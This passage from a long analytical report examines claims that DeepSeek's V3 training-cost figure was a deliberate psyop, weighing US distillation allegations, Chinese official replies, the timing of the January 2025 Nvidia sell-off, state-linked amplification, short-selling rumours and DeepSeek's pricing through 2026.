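| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February); Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview and "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano (April); Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | Updates to V3 and R1 from March 2025 onwards |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4 (July); GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August); Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | V3.1, of August 2025, at the earliest |

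At least nine of the twelve models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. The agencies may well be right about them, because DeepSeek kept the V3 name for updates throughout 2025. But DeepSeek finished the original V3 eight months before GPT-5 came out, so anything it took from GPT-5 cannot be a missing cost of that model. Only the OpenAI models in the top row support the charge that the December 2024 figure was misleading.

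The list also conflicts with the agencies' own dates. They placed the distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The simplest explanation is that the agencies merged evidence about several versions of V3 into one entry and attached the best-known cost figure to it.

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not call the figure a psyop or accuse DeepSeek of publishing it to hurt American companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the agencies alleged awareness, not direction, and called even that only "likely". The alleged awareness also concerns how Chinese companies gathered data, which officials in Beijing could have known all about without having any part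 in what DeepSeek's engineers wrote about GPU hours.

### The Chinese replies and DeepSeek's own account

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered the next day. She credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, and told the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), though the ministry's English transcript does not include that remark.

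China's commerce ministry responded differently the same day. Its spokesperson called the accusations groundless but mostly defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Neither ministry discussed the $5.6 million. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

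DeepSeek had already said where its data came from. In the V3 report, its engineers wrote that their own earlier models had produced the example answers for post-training and that human annotators had checked some of them. In their September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, Guo and colleagues added that the pre-training text came from web pages and e-books and that they had not deliberately included output from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

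Guo and colleagues also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned to reason by copying examples from OpenAI. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be sure. But other labs had got good results with the same trial-and-error method, which suggested to him that DeepSeek would not have needed OpenAI's examples.

This account contradicts what OpenAI told Congress. DeepSeek's training data and OpenAI's logs of what DeepSeek's employees requested would settle the matter, but neither company has released its records.

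## Evidence on intent, state direction and profit

Even complete records of V3's training would not show why DeepSeek published the cost, whether Chinese officials were involved, or who made money when Nvidia's shares fell. The most useful evidence about DeepSeek's motive is the order of events.

### A month in public view

DeepSeek released V3 and its stated training cost on 26 December 2024, and specialists noticed at once. That day Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget", which he put at $6 million, according to Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 achieves frontier AI performance at a fraction of the cost*. TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek releases frontier grade open weights LLM* (2025) reported that by 6 January people were arguing about what the release meant for national security. The Interconnects post warning readers not to take $5 million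 as the full cost also came out before R1.

Investors therefore had a month to read both the figure and the standard objection to it, and they did not visibly react to either. The market for renting H100 chips did react to V3, but in the opposite direction. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes SemiAnalysis as reporting that rental prices "exploded" after V3 came out, because cheaper AI increased demand for it.

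Nvidia's shares barely responded to R1's release on 20 January until Monday 27 January. Surface Area's *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar* goes through the week day by day. On Wednesday 22 January, the Bloomberg podcaster Joe Weisenthal asked on X whether DeepSeek's small budget was changing how anyone valued AI companies or the makers of their infrastructure. People on X were already debating how much DeepSeek had really spent.

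Economists studying the episode also separate these dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists V3's publication, R1's release and 27 January as three events, and calls the last a "market-recognition shock". In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, puts the main price movement between 24 and 27 January.

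Kevin Xu, a technology investor who once worked in President Obama's press office, thought the dates ruled out a publicity plan. He told ChinaTalk that the day after Christmas is the worst time to release anything if you want Western press coverage, and that R1 came out on the day of Trump's inauguration, when nobody in the West was paying attention to anything else. In his view, the only real deadline was Lunar New Year on 29 January, since Chinese companies try to ship before it much as American ones do before Christmas.

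The Christmas release was poorly timed for a provocation because most reporters were on holiday, but some people read it as a deliberate one, according to TBPN Digest.

Xu's account fits the timing of events better. The R1 paper also supports it, because it gave no training cost, and a company that wanted the cost to frighten investors would have included it there. Someone may have left an honest-looking figure in the V3 report for others to find later, but that person would have had to foresee much of what followed.

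### What set off the selling

Deutsche Bank wrote that the app's rise to the top of the App Store on the weekend before the crash drew attention to how DeepSeek had developed its model. The bank gave the training cost as "less than USD6bn", a thousand times too high, which suggests that people were not reading the technical report carefully. *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025) reported early on Monday that talk about the model's low cost had also grown over the weekend.

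Jeffrey Emanuel, an American blogger who lives in Brooklyn, also helped cause the fall in Nvidia's share price. On 24 January he wrote a 12,000-word case for shorting the stock. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, says he saw only 35 people reading it the next day. The investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant then shared it with their combined 4.4 million followers on X.

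DeepSeek was only part of Emanuel's argument. On the day of the crash, Willison (2025) explained that Emanuel had listed four things that protected Nvidia's profits, including its CUDA programming platform and fast connections between chips, and examined the threats to them. Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) also described the essay as much more complex than the headlines about DeepSeek.

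Xu thought the $500 billion Stargate announcement had raised DeepSeek's profile more than the company could have imagined. The announcement surprised much of the industry, and people who doubted that so much spending was necessary could now point to a cheap model.

Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, and Taboga does not try, partly because the selling also coincided with company earnings reports. But the pattern of losses suggests that the cost claim mattered. An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%, while Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%. Chipmakers' shares did worse than those of companies that buy chips, as one would expect if investors thought AI would need fewer chips.

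That gives Luckey's theory some support, since he thought the number was aimed at companies like Nvidia. But DeepSeek controlled only its own releases. It could not have arranged for Trump to announce Stargate the next day or for two American investors to promote Emanuel's essay.

### What Chinese state accounts did

The best evidence of a Chinese information campaign comes from Graphika, a New York company that tracks influence operations. It found that Chinese state and pro-China accounts celebrated R1's release, sometimes presenting the model's low cost and strong performance as a threat to American dominance in AI.

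Graphika gave Reuters a report on 30 January 2025 about Chinese state-linked accounts that had hyped DeepSeek's AI launch. The accounts included those of diplomats, embassies and state media, and posted on X, Facebook, Instagram and the Chinese services Toutiao and Weibo, according to Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*. Graphika also found a video on a YouTube channel that behaved like part of Shadow Play, a coordinated pro-China network of at least 30 channels.

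Discussion of DeepSeek on X rose slightly after 20 January, then much more from Friday 24 January through the weekend. These increases include all discussion, so they do not show how much the state accounts contributed. Neither Graphika's public summary nor the Reuters story gives a number of posts or viewers. The accounts may have helped spread the story or joined in as it was already spreading.

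Other publications have repeated the finding without adding to it. The Soufan Center's *The Geopolitics of DeepSeek* (2025) cites Graphika as a reason for caution about "strategic storytelling". The House Select Committee on China cites the same research in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, its report of 16 April 2025. The committee's four main findings concern user data, censorship, distillation and chips. They do not include a false training cost, even though the committee was critical of DeepSeek.

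Embassies routinely promote national successes. Officials would have had to be involved by 26 December to have planned the figure, but the activity Graphika described began almost four weeks later, with R1's release. Graphika's research is good evidence that the Chinese state used DeepSeek's success for propaganda and that low cost was part of the message, but not that anyone invented the cost for that purpose.

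### DeepSeek's ties to the state

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting where China's premier, Li Qiang, consulted people from several fields about the government's annual work report. Xu told ChinaTalk that Liang was probably the only person there who built general AI models, and that the others came from fields such as science, sport and robotics. According to the most reliable leak, Liang said that DeepSeek needed more chips and that American export controls hurt.

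The meeting shows that senior officials knew about Liang by January, but it provides little evidence about the figure his company had published 25 days earlier.

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek at the time. Maginative reported that the company had not sought outside investment, while Xu said Liang had tried to raise venture capital and failed because Chinese investors did not want to fund such an idealistic project. The accounts conflict, but neither mentions a state backer.

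The House committee found looser connections. DeepSeek operated in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, and the committee described ties to state-linked hardware distributors and to Zhejiang Lab, a research institution with a role in national strategy. It also noted that Liang had studied under a researcher whose work had military applications. Many Chinese technology companies have similar connections. The committee's legal argument is more serious, because Chinese law can compel companies to share data and censor their models, which gives the state ways to pressure DeepSeek. However, the committee produced no evidence that the state had instructed the company on the V3 report.

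TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025) summarises a June 2025 interview about the release with Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND. It concludes that the release was "almost certainly not a state-coordinated influence operation". DeepSeek had already publicly committed to releasing its weights. R1 also caused a stir because it was the first reasoning model many people had used. OpenAI kept its own behind a paid tier, which Beijing could not have arranged.

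According to a theory in the same summary, Beijing's crackdown on high-frequency trading may have left High-Flyer with more chips than it could use and pushed it towards AI. If so, the state would be an unlikely sponsor of DeepSeek.

DeepSeek later received state money. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising $7 billion from investors including the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. This is weak evidence of state direction in 2024. By 2026 DeepSeek was one of China's best-known companies, and a national AI fund would have wanted a share of it whether or not officials had ever discussed its training costs. The crash may also have helped attract the money. A state investment made before V3 would be much stronger evidence.

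### Whether High-Flyer bet against Nvidia

Luckey and Bill Ackman had reason to suspect that High-Flyer had bet on the crash. Liang controlled both the fund and DeepSeek, and the House committee said the two functioned like one integrated ecosystem.

Nobody has published evidence of such a trade. Xu dismissed the idea as "conspiracy theory mumbo jumbo", though he had no trading records either. According to Caproasia, the inquiry into High-Flyer that has become public was an investigation of the fund's head of market operations, Li Cheng, over illegal kickbacks rather than a trade of this kind.

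The lack of evidence does not rule out a bet by High-Flyer, because American rules did not require investors to publish their individual short positions. China's capital controls would have made it harder for a mainland fund to move large sums into American markets, but they would not have restricted money already held abroad in the same way. Regulators could look for a trade in brokers' records.

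The size of the rumoured profit is much easier to doubt. The social media rumour that Minevich repeated had High-Flyer alone making $6–8 billion. All Nvidia short sellers together made about $6.6 billion that Monday, according to an estimate by the data company Ortex reported in Deccan Herald's *Nvidia short bets rake in over $6 billion in profits*. Perhaps someone attributed the total for all short sellers to one fund.

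The trade would also have been riskier than it looks in hindsight. Someone who bet on an immediate fall when R1 came out would have waited four trading days with little reward. Waiting would have cost more with short-dated options, which lose value each day the price doesn't move.

### Whether the price was artificially low

Khosla's claim about pricing is easier to test because other companies can host DeepSeek's open models. As Taboga points out, the cost of renting chips then limits their prices, whatever DeepSeek charges.

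A host that serves the model cheaply shows that low prices are possible, but an expensive host may just have poor software. *DeepSeek v3*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes an engineer who had V3 running on eight AMD chips by the end of December 2024. It produced 17 tokens a second, about a tenth of the speed he expected. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to around $260 per million tokens, when DeepSeek was charging 28 cents. Commercial hosts do far better because they tune their software and serve many users at once.

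Amazon's cloud service charged $5.40 per million tokens of R1's output in 2025, about two and a half times DeepSeek's own price. OpenAI had charged $60 for the same amount of output from o1-preview. So R1 was still more than 90% cheaper than o1-preview when an American company paid to run it.

Prices for open models in general support the same conclusion. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends users' requests to different providers. Between May and September 2025, open models there cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, and closed models cost $1.86. Xu guessed that DeepSeek was selling at or slightly above cost.

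DeepSeek also raised its prices at an odd time for a company trying to drive out competitors. It launched V3 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, but Willison noted in December that it had announced an increase to $0.27 and $1.10 from 8 February 2025. The increase was due less than two weeks after the crash, when DeepSeek was gaining many new users.

Open weights make ordinary predatory pricing difficult. If DeepSeek raised its prices once its competitors had gone, other hosts could offer the same model for less. A government that only wanted to hurt American companies might not care about recovering its losses, and giving away a good model would hurt them more than selling one cheaply. Lovely reported that OpenAI soon released a small reasoning model at roughly double DeepSeek's price, so DeepSeek did put pressure on American prices.

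Hosting cannot show whether DeepSeek's prices covered its research, because a host gets the finished model for free. But American AI companies were also losing money after paying for research, and few people would call their prices a state operation.

DeepSeek was still cheap in 2026. Its V4-Flash model cost $0.14 per million tokens of input and $0.28 for output, the same as V3 at its launch. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) gives estimates from the research firm Artificial Analysis of what it cost to run each model on a benchmark test:

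| Model | Average cost per test |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.03 |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | $0.86 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 |

V4-Flash was also the weakest of the four, so the table does not compare equal products. The table shows what customers pay, and DeepSeek's own costs could be higher. Still, a subsidy meant to drive out competitors would have been running for more than a year and a half by then, and the market had more competitors than when it began.

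### Nvidia and American investment after the crash

If the aim was to stop Americans investing in AI, it failed quickly. Lovely writes that in the week of the crash, SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation close to $300 billion. The Nasdaq 100 recovered its losses within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak-out, the AI industry has adjusted*.

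A year later Nvidia was worth $4.59 trillion, and its shares were 58% above their low after the crash, according to the financial site Fintool. Analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to spend about $475 billion on capital projects in 2026. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

Cheaper AI seems to have increased the demand for chips. When people can use a resource more efficiently, they often use more of it in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026.

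These figures make Khosla's fear that customers would switch look more plausible. The share of OpenRouter's traffic going to the four leading American labs' closed models fell from 64% to 23%. But almost all of that drop came after January 2026, when DeepSeek had many Chinese competitors. The American labs' traffic also grew nearly fortyfold over the period.

None of this shows what anyone intended in 2024, because a plan can fail and an accident can do a lot of damage. Luckey inferred a plan from the fall in share prices, but by the same reasoning the recovery would show that DeepSeek had been trying to help Nvidia. A short seller could have profited without the fall lasting, so the recovery isn't evidence for or against High-Flyer having done so.

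### The psyop charge returns in 2026

By September 2026 Americans were using the word "psyop" against critics of AI at home. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk applied it to a former Anthropic employee's resignation post and that the investor Garry Tan called the debate over data centres "a documented psyop". Chinese state media made similar accusations in return, claiming that American calls for AI safety hid a plan to hold China back.

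A real influence operation had targeted the debate over data centres. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), OpenAI reported in June that users it linked to a Chinese government contractor had used ChatGPT to make comic strips about electricity prices. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the comics on X. The campaign attracted little attention, and Americans were already arguing about data centres before it began.
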